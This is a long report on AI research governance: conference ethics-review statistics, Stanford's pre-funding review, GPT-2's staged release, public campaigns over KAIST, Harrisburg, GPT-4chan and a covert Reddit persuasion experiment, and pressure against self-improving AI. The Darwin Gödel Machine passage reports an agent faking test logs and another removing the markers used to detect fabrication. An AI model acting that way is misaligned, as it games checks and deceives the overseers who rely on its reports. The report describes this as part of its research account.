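This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, but the public has little part in it. NeurIPS does not reveal which papers reviewers have flagged, and if it accepts Hana's paper, she decides whether to publish the ethics review. ICLR is more open. It posts reviews online during the discussion, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name.

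### How many papers reviewers flag and reject

In 2020 NeurIPS sent papers to ethics review only if they had received strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers went to ethics review, and VentureBeat (2020) reported that reviewers rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The following year the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those it was likely to reject anyway. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they wanted to educate authors and prompt reflection more than to police them.

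| Conference | Papers flagged | Outcomes the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 of 1,797 (8%) | No figure for rejections |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 8 accepted after required changes, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 discussed in detail, 5 conditionally accepted |
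| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | No figure for rejections |

NAACL (2021), a conference on language technology, gave its reviewers a list of ethical questions to consider for each paper, which may be why they flagged a larger share. ICLR reported that the papers it rejected after ethical flags in 2023 failed on technical merit, so it apparently rejected none for ethical reasons alone. The NeurIPS figures for 2022 are also uncertain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, whereas NeurIPS (2023) later gave 362 for the same year.

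Outright rejection is rare, but rejections alone understate the effect of the reviews because some authors improve their papers voluntarily. In 2021, authors responded to 31 percent of the ethics reviews, and some reported making significant improvements. Authors withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers, compared with 20 percent of all submissions. Some may have wanted to avoid an ethical dispute, but reviewers had also flagged papers simply because they disliked them, so the flagged papers may have been weaker to begin with. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers never started because they expected ethical questions.

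The chairs of the 2023 ethics review saw that year's lower share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In the main track, the fall from 3.5 to 3.2 percent may only reflect a change in the review form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming a problem, as they did for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. Without those 80, the 2022 rate would be 2.7 percent, so flags that named a problem became more common in 2023. The 2023 form required reviewers to pick a category, and some who would otherwise have left it blank may have picked one for that reason. The fall from 25 to 11 percent in the datasets and benchmarks track is better evidence for the chairs' view.

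### Whether the right papers get reviewed

Whether a paper is flagged for ethics review depends heavily on who reviews it. In an experiment on the consistency of peer review, NeurIPS gave 882 of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were in both groups. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of 0.6 papers, so the flags were not entirely random. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a one in seven chance that the other did too.

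The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, when a paper had two ethics reviewers, both found a problem in about 39 percent of cases, neither did in about 35 percent, and they split over the remaining 26 percent. Some disagreement is normal among experts, but an author whose reviewers split might reasonably feel that the result depended on luck.

Many flags were mistakes. In 2022, for example, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category. The ethics chairs checked them all by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which cover several language technology conferences, say that reviewers flag papers merely because a section is missing or the author filled in a form badly. These false alarms take time from volunteers who may have only two weeks to read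 five papers.

Reviewers also overlooked papers that should have gone to ethics review. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs searched the submissions for keywords late in the process and found papers on generating faces or voices, or that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Such a search would probably catch Hana's paper even if no reviewer thought of fraud. It would be much less likely to catch a new kind of danger, because the organisers have to know which words to look for.

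### Review before funding at Stanford

NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021. It rejected the paper because the authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline for the final version. If someone had raised the problem before the project began, the authors might have been able to plan around it.

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, PNAS, 2021) describes how Stanford University tried this. Universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in studies. But under US federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board would ask whether the volunteers whose voices Hana recorded had consented, but not whether criminals might use her software on other people.

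The Ethics and Society Review covers those wider effects. Researchers who apply for a grant from a participating programme write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement. If the panel is not satisfied, it discusses the project with the researchers and may ask them to add or strengthen safeguards. Researchers receive the money only after completing the process.

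In its first year the panel worked with an AI grant programme at Stanford and reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the research would affect, unrepresentative data, and the risk that others would misuse the work. It eventually cleared all the projects. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 15 of them (58 percent) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be between 37 and 77 percent.

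These results are encouraging, but the people who ran the scheme also evaluated it, and researchers may have overstated its influence out of politeness. The study also did not compare the projects with similar ones that had no review. It does show that a panel can require researchers to discuss harm before they receive funding without making them hostile to the process.

Early review helps because researchers can still change their plans without losing much work. Before Hana has written any code, she could decide to build a detector for fake voices at the same time, or to work only with patients who have recorded their own speech. After two years of work, she has a thesis to finish and strong reasons to defend what she has built. The panel can also withhold something she needs to start, whereas a conference can only refuse to publish work that already exists.

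Reviewers know less about a project's possible harms at the start than when it is finished. A project to create synthetic voices for patients might unexpectedly produce a method that can copy anyone's voice, and the panel that approved the original plan would not learn of this unless the researchers returned to it. A university could ask for a second review when a project changes direction, and a conference could check whether the researchers had done what they promised.

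According to Luccioni and colleagues, Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind all said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own internal reviews. If so, the conference may have had more influence by encouraging earlier reviews elsewhere than by rejecting papers.

### Preprints, company secrets and missing expertise

Hana can share her work before NeurIPS reviews it. The conference, like ICML and ICLR, allows authors to post a preprint, a version of the paper put online without peer review. If she posts her paper and code in May, anyone can copy them before the ethics reviewers start work in July. The reviewers could still persuade her to add a warning to the paper or take down the code, but she could not recall the copies. Hecht and colleagues asked technology journalists to question researchers about the possible harms of work posted as preprints, and some of the group thought that the press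 should avoid covering preprints altogether.

Conferences have even less influence over work that nobody submits, and a frontier developer can use a model or sell access to it without publishing a paper. Companies also choose which papers their staff may submit, as Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru showed. Internal ethics reviewers can examine secret work early in a project, but they usually answer to the same executives as the project team.

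Even when a dangerous paper reaches an ethics reviewer, the reviewer may know little about the danger. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS had expertise in discrimination and bias but only 13 in legal compliance, although similar numbers of papers were flagged for the two problems. None of that year's seven categories dealt specifically with models that escape human control or help someone make a weapon. The 2026 form has a "safety and security" category broad enough to include such papers. But a specialist in the privacy of medical records may not be able to judge whether a new training method would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

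Conferences may struggle to find enough specialists. Hecht told Quartz in 2020 that responsible AI was a sideshow at most institutions, and submissions to NeurIPS have grown a great deal since then. Some reviewers may already be taking shortcuts. In the forum post *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, root (2025), who attended the conference's open meeting, says the organisers mentioned that AI models had written some of the ethics reviews. The post gives no number, and there may have been only a few cases.

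### GPT-2 and the penalty for caution

Peers can also discourage researchers from being careful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the full size and held back the largest one, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It planned to release larger versions in stages while watching for misuse.

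Many AI researchers were annoyed that OpenAI had delayed releasing the model. Anima Anandkumar, who directed research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its results. Critics suspected that the company was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. They also argued that a government or a well-funded criminal group could build its own version, so the delay would mostly hurt academics who could not afford to build one. Supporters replied that the field needed to practise withholding models before it built a really dangerous one, and that OpenAI had at least started the discussion.

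In August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This supports the critics' claim that others could catch up quickly. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. That does not settle the argument, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

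OpenAI would have faced less criticism if it had released the model, and a junior researcher who watched the dispute might keep similar doubts about her own work to herself. The critics may still have been right to complain. A company that describes its model as too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is, and outsiders who cannot test it have no good way to tell a sincere warning from marketing. OpenAI could have answered part of this criticism by giving independent researchers the full model from the start and letting them publish their own assessment of the risks.

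In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations to encourage better habits. Individual researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harms, and treat discussion of those harms as normal. Leaders of research organisations should review the possible consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should judge papers partly on how well they deal with possible consequences, and set up a separate process for reviewing risky work.

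The advice to commend people is aimed at the problem that GPT-2 exposed, and NeurIPS has adopted something similar. Under its handbook, reviewers should generally reward authors for being open about possible harms, but the top scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. An author who mentions a serious harm she cannot fix draws attention to it, while one who says nothing will often escape a flag because reviewers raise them inconsistently. Honest authors will have an advantage only if reviewers follow the advice and get better at noticing harms that others leave out.

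### The charge of political judgement

In December 2020, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected to ethics review altogether. He found it alarming that NeurIPS was rejecting papers because of it, and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias and when policing ethics had become its business. The blog post *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020) reproduces part of the exchange that followed. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that critics like him lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work.

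Chowdhury has a point about expertise, because assessing how a technology affects people takes training that most machine learning researchers do not have. But experts can be biased too, and a panel whose members mostly share political views may mistake those views for professional standards.

Hecht and colleagues give a better answer for disclosure, arguing that an author and a reviewer can disagree about whether automating a job is good for society and still agree that the paper should mention the people who may lose their work. But they admit that grant reviewers have to decide whether a project's harm outweighs its benefit, and they advise those reviewers to interpret the rules generously until the field develops clearer standards.

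Current rules, however, go beyond disclosure. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Many researchers support this ban, but someone who thinks a democracy under attack needs better weapons could reasonably call it a political position. NeurIPS also asks authors to obey local laws, except where compliance would have violated human rights, so someone has to decide which laws fall under the exception. Luccioni and colleagues report that reviewers in 2022 already worried about how to apply one standard fairly to authors from countries with different laws and ethical traditions.

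A conference that refused to consider harm would still make value judgments, because its reviewers decide which research is important enough to publish. A paper's promise to cut the cost of call centres by replacing their staff also implies a view of whose interests count. Conferences therefore have to decide how much power to give ethics reviewers. Under the present rules these reviewers only advise, which limits the damage a biased one can do. A clear rule, such as the one on weapons, also gives authors fair warning and leaves less room for a reviewer's politics than a vague duty to avoid harm.

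Domingos's suspicion would be easier to test if conferences such as NeurIPS published their reasons for each ethical rejection, with the authors' names removed. Outsiders could then check whether a conference treated similar papers alike. NeurIPS currently lets authors decide whether to publish an ethics review, but only if it has accepted their paper. This excludes rejected authors, who have the strongest grounds for complaint.

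## Public objections to single research projects

Conference reviewers can judge only work submitted to them, but anyone can object to a project they hear about, whether it is a newly opened laboratory or a model that one person has put online. The objection alone rarely has serious consequences for the people behind the project.

A public objection to a research project can fail at any of four steps. First, someone outside the project has to notice it, often through a press release or a news article. Critics then have to explain the harm and what they want done about it. Endorsements from respected people give outsiders a reason to take the objection seriously, and they also put the reputation of the researchers' employer at risk. Finally, an institution that controls something the project needs, such as funding, publication or web hosting, has to respond.

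### The boycott of KAIST

The boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, began with a newspaper article. In February 2018 KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a joint centre for military AI. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that they were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, and described such arms in general as finding and destroying targets without human control. A Hanwha official listed four narrower tasks for the centre: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking.

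Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote privately to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Hsu reports in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh proposed a boycott after two weeks without a reply. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

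Shin gave that assurance almost immediately. He told Times Higher Education that he was "saddened" by the threat and that the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018). The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it. In TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018), Walsh called it "an overnight success" and pointed out that he had been asking privately for the same assurance for more than a month.

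Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that KAIST kept both the centre and its partnership with Hanwha. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the boycott letter, thought KAIST's assurance was the best the signatories could hope for unless it repudiated the contract.

Eight years later, OhmyNews' *전 세계 50여 명 연구자들의 카이스트 보이콧, 약속은 지켜졌나* (2026), a Korean opinion article, argued that KAIST had neither kept nor broken its promise, because the university never defined meaningful human control and nobody monitored what it did. Without a definition, a developer could claim human control even if AI chose the target and planned the attack, as long as a person pressed the last button. KAIST's military work has also grown. It set up a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to develop self-driving military vehicles, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero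 Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, and it will support one of five planned defence AI hubs, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026). Neither project proves that KAIST broke its promise, since a self-driving vehicle does not necessarily select targets.

### Predicting criminality from faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could tell whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". Two professors and Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student and former New York police officer, had written a paper about it. According to the press release, Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, would include the paper in a book series. The university took the release down after harsh criticism but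 later issued an identical one, according to VentureBeat.

A group of scholars then formed the Coalition for Critical Technology and wrote an open letter to Springer. More than twenty people contributed to the early drafts, according to the coalition's *Who We Are*, and the letter soon had over 1,000 signatures. Biometric Update lists Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji among the signatories, all well known for research on bias in facial recognition. The coalition argued that the software could only learn from records of whom the police and courts had punished. Because both treat people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, the software would learn to do the same.

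The software would be dangerous even if the university's figure were right. If the police scanned 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals, and the software classified 80 percent of each group correctly, it would flag 80 criminals and 1,980 innocent people. About 96 percent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

The coalition asked Springer to withdraw the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. It also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. The researchers presented their software as a way to reduce implicit bias in policing, according to iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped*. One of them, Nathaniel Ashby, had promised in May to publish details that would address the criticism, but he would not tell VentureBeat what had changed. The university and a co-author also refused to give MIT Technology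 Review a copy of the paper, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, so outsiders had to judge the research mainly by its press release.

Springer announced that it would not publish the paper, and told VentureBeat that it had never accepted it. Springer said the series editor had decided to reject the paper on 16 June, after peer review, and had told the authors on 22 June. The hosts of Radical AI's *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline* recall hundreds of people sharing the letter on Twitter on 23 June. If Springer's dates are right, the letter almost certainly did not cause the rejection. The criticism in May might have influenced the reviewers, but Springer keeps its reviews confidential. The coalition kept campaigning for its two broader demands.

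### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a language model called GPT-4chan on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He had trained it on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racist abuse. Kilcher had let the model post there more than 30,000 times without telling readers that it was a bot, and he described the project as a prank.

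When other researchers objected, Kilcher asked for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm and complained that one critic had ignored the question. The question was reasonable for the bot's effect on 4chan, where people were already posting similar abuse. However, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and anyone who downloaded the model could use it to flood a website where such abuse was less common. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" and thought the company would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then cut it off. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022).

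On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich began circulating a statement that condemned Kilcher's deployment of the model, as The Gradient (2022) records. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including some from people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories accepted that someone could have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher releasing the bot on unsuspecting people, and wrote that his actions "deserve censure", as AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports.

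The signatories did not ask any institution to act, and Hugging Face had already done so. They may still have helped establish a social norm, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. But Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called it "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" to aim such a letter at a single independent researcher.

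### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test how well AI could persuade people who did not know they were in a study. The Decoder reports that over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. Some accounts had false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

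The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators, who alerted its 3.8 million users in April 2025. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and filed a complaint with the university. They wanted a public apology and wanted the study to remain unpublished. They also complained that the researchers had started tailoring comments to individual users without asking for another ethics review. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users.

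The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that studying AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. They also said they had protected users' safety and tailored comments only to broad characteristics. They had a point about the method, because a downloaded copy of the forum cannot show whether a real person would change their mind. But they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate both people and AI models without knowing which was which.

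The university initially defended the core of the study, despite a formal warning about it. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the study (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

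### Why some objections had more effect

| Case | How specific the demand was | Who had leverage | Stage of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | One assurance, with its key term undefined | Researchers whose collaboration KAIST wanted | Centre newly opened | Assurance given; centre and partnership continued |
| Harrisburg, 2020 | Clear for the paper, broad for the publishing industry | Springer, which controlled publication | Paper written but unpublished | Paper already rejected; broader demands still open |
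| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Censure only | Hugging Face, which hosted the model | Model released and bot already used | Access cut off before the statement; copies remained |
| Zurich, 2025 | Apology and no publication | The university, and Reddit through the threat of a lawsuit | Experiment finished, results unpublished | Results withheld; university investigation |

The KAIST case is the best evidence that going public can work, because Walsh had already tried asking privately for the same thing. But the boycott was not the only pressure on the university. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), KAIST denied any intention to build autonomous weapons after the magazine contacted it, before the letter's scheduled release. The university may have been responding as much to the prospect of bad publicity as to the loss of visiting professors.

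The number of signatures seems to have mattered less than whether critics reached someone who could act. Hugging Face cut off access to GPT-4chan two weeks before hundreds of researchers condemned it. In the Zurich case, the university defended the study when the moderators complained, and agreed to keep the results unpublished only after Reddit threatened to sue. The moderators may still have needed to publicize the experiment, since Reddit said it had not known about it.

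Timing limited what each institution could do. Springer could keep an unpublished paper out of its series, but Hugging Face could not recall the more than 1,000 copies of a model already distributed, and the University of Zurich could not undo a deception that had already lasted four months. The signatories of the KAIST letter acted early enough to change the whole project, but they also had the least evidence of what the centre would do because it had barely started work.

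These four cases are well known partly because an institution responded. Suppose critics object publicly to 100 projects and institutions act in response to 10 of the objections. If journalists cover all 10 successes but only 2 of the 90 failures, readers will see a success rate of 10 in 12, or 83 percent, when the real rate is 10 percent. The cases can show how an objection leads to consequences, but not how often. They also differ in too many ways to show whether, for example, a more specific demand would have helped the critics of GPT-4chan.

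### What public shaming can cost

Critics can accuse people of something they are not doing. The KAIST campaign relied heavily on one newspaper article. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the campaign's final press release, which treated the article's general definition of AI weapons as a description of what the laboratory was developing. Walsh also told Times Higher Education he had been advised that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, but one of the four tasks Hanwha had listed was a training system. He also said Hanwha Systems had been blacklisted for producing cluster munitions, and the company replied that its parent, Hanwha Corporation, made them.

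The critics still had good reasons to be suspicious. Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked about combining AI with existing weapons systems, and KAIST had not answered Walsh's questions. According to Park, KAIST also removed the news of the centre's opening from its website after the boycott began. But a mistake in an open letter can reach many more people than the correction, particularly when the signatories are famous.

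Harassment is a danger even if every signatory behaves well. If 100,000 people read a post condemning a doctoral student and one in 1,000 sends the student an abusive message, the student gets 100 such messages, and the post's author can do little to stop them. A university has a press office and lawyers to deal with public anger. Korn was a student when news reports named him, and some also mentioned his police career, which readers could easily take as a clue to his motives.

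When critics object only to a project's method, other researchers may still conclude that the whole subject is too dangerous to study. The GPT-4chan statement tried to prevent this by accepting that some people have good reasons to train models on hateful text. But a student who wants to build a hate speech filter may remember only that hundreds of researchers condemned someone for training on 4chan. The Harrisburg coalition, by contrast, deliberately objected to a whole kind of research. If it was right that nobody can measure criminality from a face, researchers lose little by abandoning the attempt. But a publisher that refused every such study might also reject one showing that commercial software for this purpose did not work.

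Public criticism can also spread the work it condemns. Some people who downloaded GPT-4chan may have heard of it from its critics, though Kilcher's own audience was large enough to account for many of the downloads. In the Zurich case, the moderators wanted to keep the results out of print, but news coverage publicised the 137 deltas. Readers learned that AI had apparently changed many people's minds, but they had no peer-reviewed paper in which to check the claim. The Harrisburg letter carried less of this risk because the researchers it criticised had not released anything that readers could download and use.

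### Safeguards and their limits

One obvious safeguard is to ask the authors for a response before going public. Walsh did this with KAIST, and its silence made the boycott easier to justify. If the Harrisburg coalition had asked Springer about the paper and got a prompt answer, it might have learned that the editor had already decided to reject the paper, and could have concentrated on its demands about similar research. But Springer did not answer VentureBeat until 25 June, so the coalition might have waited without getting a reply.

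Waiting would have been worse in the GPT-4chan case, because people could download more copies of the model every day. Critics could have contacted Hugging Face first, since the platform could restrict the model without Kilcher's agreement. On Reddit, the moderators had to consider users who had confided in someone they believed was a fellow survivor of sexual assault. Those users had a strong claim to know the truth, even before the researchers had finished explaining themselves.

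Critics can also focus on the work without discussing the researchers' character. The KAIST letter did this well by naming none of the 25 university researchers due to work at the centre. This is harder with GPT-4chan because the signatories accepted that such a model could have legitimate uses. They objected to one man's decision to deploy it on a forum, which they could hardly discuss without discussing him. They could still have described what he did and why it was wrong without calling for censure. The Zurich moderators could complain to a university that knew who its researchers were, so they had less need to expose individuals to public anger.

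The penalty should also fall mainly on the people responsible. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). KAIST had 60 professors working on AI, and a specialist in medical robots could have lost her foreign collaborators because of a contract she had never seen. But a boycott of the centre alone would probably have achieved little, because few signatories would have worked with a military laboratory anyway. The signatories reduced the unfairness by making the boycott conditional and ending it quickly.

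The target of a campaign has a reason to cooperate when the campaign states clearly what would end it. Shin knew what he had to promise, whereas Kilcher could do nothing that would oblige the signatories to withdraw their condemnation. Outsiders must also be able to check whether the condition has been met. Anyone can find out whether Springer has published a paper, but nobody outside KAIST can easily tell whether a person has meaningful control over a weapon it helps to develop. Walsh and his colleagues could have asked the university to define the term, publish a yearly list of the centre's projects and let an outside engineer inspect any system that selects targets.

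## Social pressure against self-improving AI systems

The critics of KAIST had to persuade only one university. But several rival companies are now working towards AI that improves itself, mostly in private, so no single institution can end the research by withdrawing its support. Critics also disagree about which part of the research they want to stop.

### Three kinds of work with one name

Some AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) whenever AI contributes to improving a model, and others only when AI does so fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). By the broader definition, RSI began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the article that people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

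Most of this work is AI-assisted research, in which people choose the experiments and decide what to do with the results. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Techzine quotes Anthropic's warning that the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

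Other systems edit their own code within limits that people have set. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, among others, published one called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it tests its changes instead. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, an agent from the system's archive proposes a change to its own code, and the system builds the new version and tests it on programming problems. Working versions join the archive, including some weak ones, because a weak version can lead to a strong one several rounds later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of one set of problems, up from 20 percent at the start.

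The researchers relied on a sandbox, time limits and their own monitoring instead of having someone approve each edit in advance. An agent could change its own code but not the language model behind it, and the archive recorded where every version came from. That record proved useful when one agent wrote fake log entries that made it look as though it had run tests. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrication, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect it.

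In a development loop without human approval, AI would choose the research, change the training method and train its own successor. Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints a passage from June in which Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that such a loop was not inevitable.

The line between assistance and autonomy is blurred. In September Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development, which meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Supervision can become a formality. An engineer who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

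### How disapproval could slow the work

Disapproval could make it harder to hire people. If one in five suitable researchers refused to automate AI research, companies would have to pay the others more or accept weaker candidates. The people who took the jobs might lose status, for example if universities stopped inviting them to speak. Investors and grant-makers might withdraw money, and conferences might refuse papers. Companies can automate their research in private without publishing it, so pressure on publication would mostly affect academic projects such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose designers published their methods and their system's failures.

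*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use rules or incentives to make researchers choose safer designs whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want those designs. A licensing law would be extrinsic. Intrinsic measures include social norms, messages from people whom researchers respect, and stigma, which is lasting disapproval of an activity or the people who do it. Stigma can work intrinsically, by leading a researcher to agree that the work is wrong, but it can also work extrinsically, by making her fear losing friends. A researcher who avoids the work only out of that fear might return to it if nobody could find out.

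Baum warns that researchers' reactions can decide whether a rule works. Laws that require people to clean up after their dogs succeed with almost no enforcement because most owners accept them. But some people think a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag-burning in protest. AI researchers who feel outsiders are attacking their field might similarly defend work they would otherwise question. Baum drew these examples from outside AI because there was little research on how AI researchers respond to such pressure.

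Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, is much more confident that stigma can work. In 2023 he predicted that unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could provoke a moral backlash strong enough to delay human-level AI beyond 2043. People with other career options would leave the field, investors would avoid it, and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. He expected laws to pass more easily once the public considered the work evil, as had happened with chemical weapons and human cloning. He thought AI researchers would be especially vulnerable because they were used to high status and had little practice resisting public contempt.

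Miller first predicted a backlash and later called for one. He argued that people who say AI companies are endangering everyone's children will not seem to believe their own warning if they refuse to condemn the staff. He wanted critics to ostracise those staff, including people who work on safety, and then offer them a way back through whistleblowing.

Miller's critics questioned both the prediction and the tactic. One pointed out that the internet and video games also have uses that many people find disgusting, yet governments have not banned them. Human-level AI also promises much larger profits than cloning did, and its ingredients, such as computing power, are useful throughout the economy. Another was willing to call the work evil but thought that calling a person evil ends the conversations that gradually change people's minds. A researcher who works on alignment at OpenAI because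 he takes the risks seriously objected to Nazi comparisons in the discussion and said they put him off talking to people with such views. Miller answered that a decade of polite conversation had not slowed the companies down.

The OpenAI researcher's reaction is the kind Baum warned about. Miller's approach might still deter students who have not yet chosen a career, since they have less to defend. But if it drives out safety researchers first, the work could continue with fewer people checking it.

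### Why one refusal can matter

A researcher may disapprove of a project but keep working on it until enough colleagues refuse. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. Suppose a company asks 100 researchers to build an AI development loop that runs without human approval, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever the others do. Her refusal is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, their two refusals are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have refused.

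If the single threshold of 1 were raised to 2, one person would still refuse, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the other 99 would build the loop. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A manager who saw one refusal might conclude that almost everyone supported the project, although the group's opinions had barely changed.

A second person who refused unconditionally would restart the process. The two people with thresholds of 2 would join, making four, and refusal would spread to the whole group. A pledge that took effect only after 50 people signed could do the same. The 50 researchers with thresholds of 49 or less could all sign without fear of acting too early, and the rest would then follow. In a real company, people do not know exactly how many colleagues have refused, and a chief scientist's refusal would count for more than a new recruit's.

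Companies can have thresholds too. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy could have required it to stop developing a model even if its competitors carried on, which is like a threshold of 0. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains, the company dropped that promise in February 2026. It now says it will consider delaying if it is ahead of its rivals and believes continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. If every company waits for another to go first, none will stop, even if all would prefer a slower race.

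### Earlier attempts to stop a line of research

In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that self-replicating machines or organisms would escape human control. His essay led to a long debate but no moratorium, and the US government increased its funding for nanotechnology soon afterwards. Joy objected to parts of three large fields with many useful applications, and he did not list which experiments to stop.

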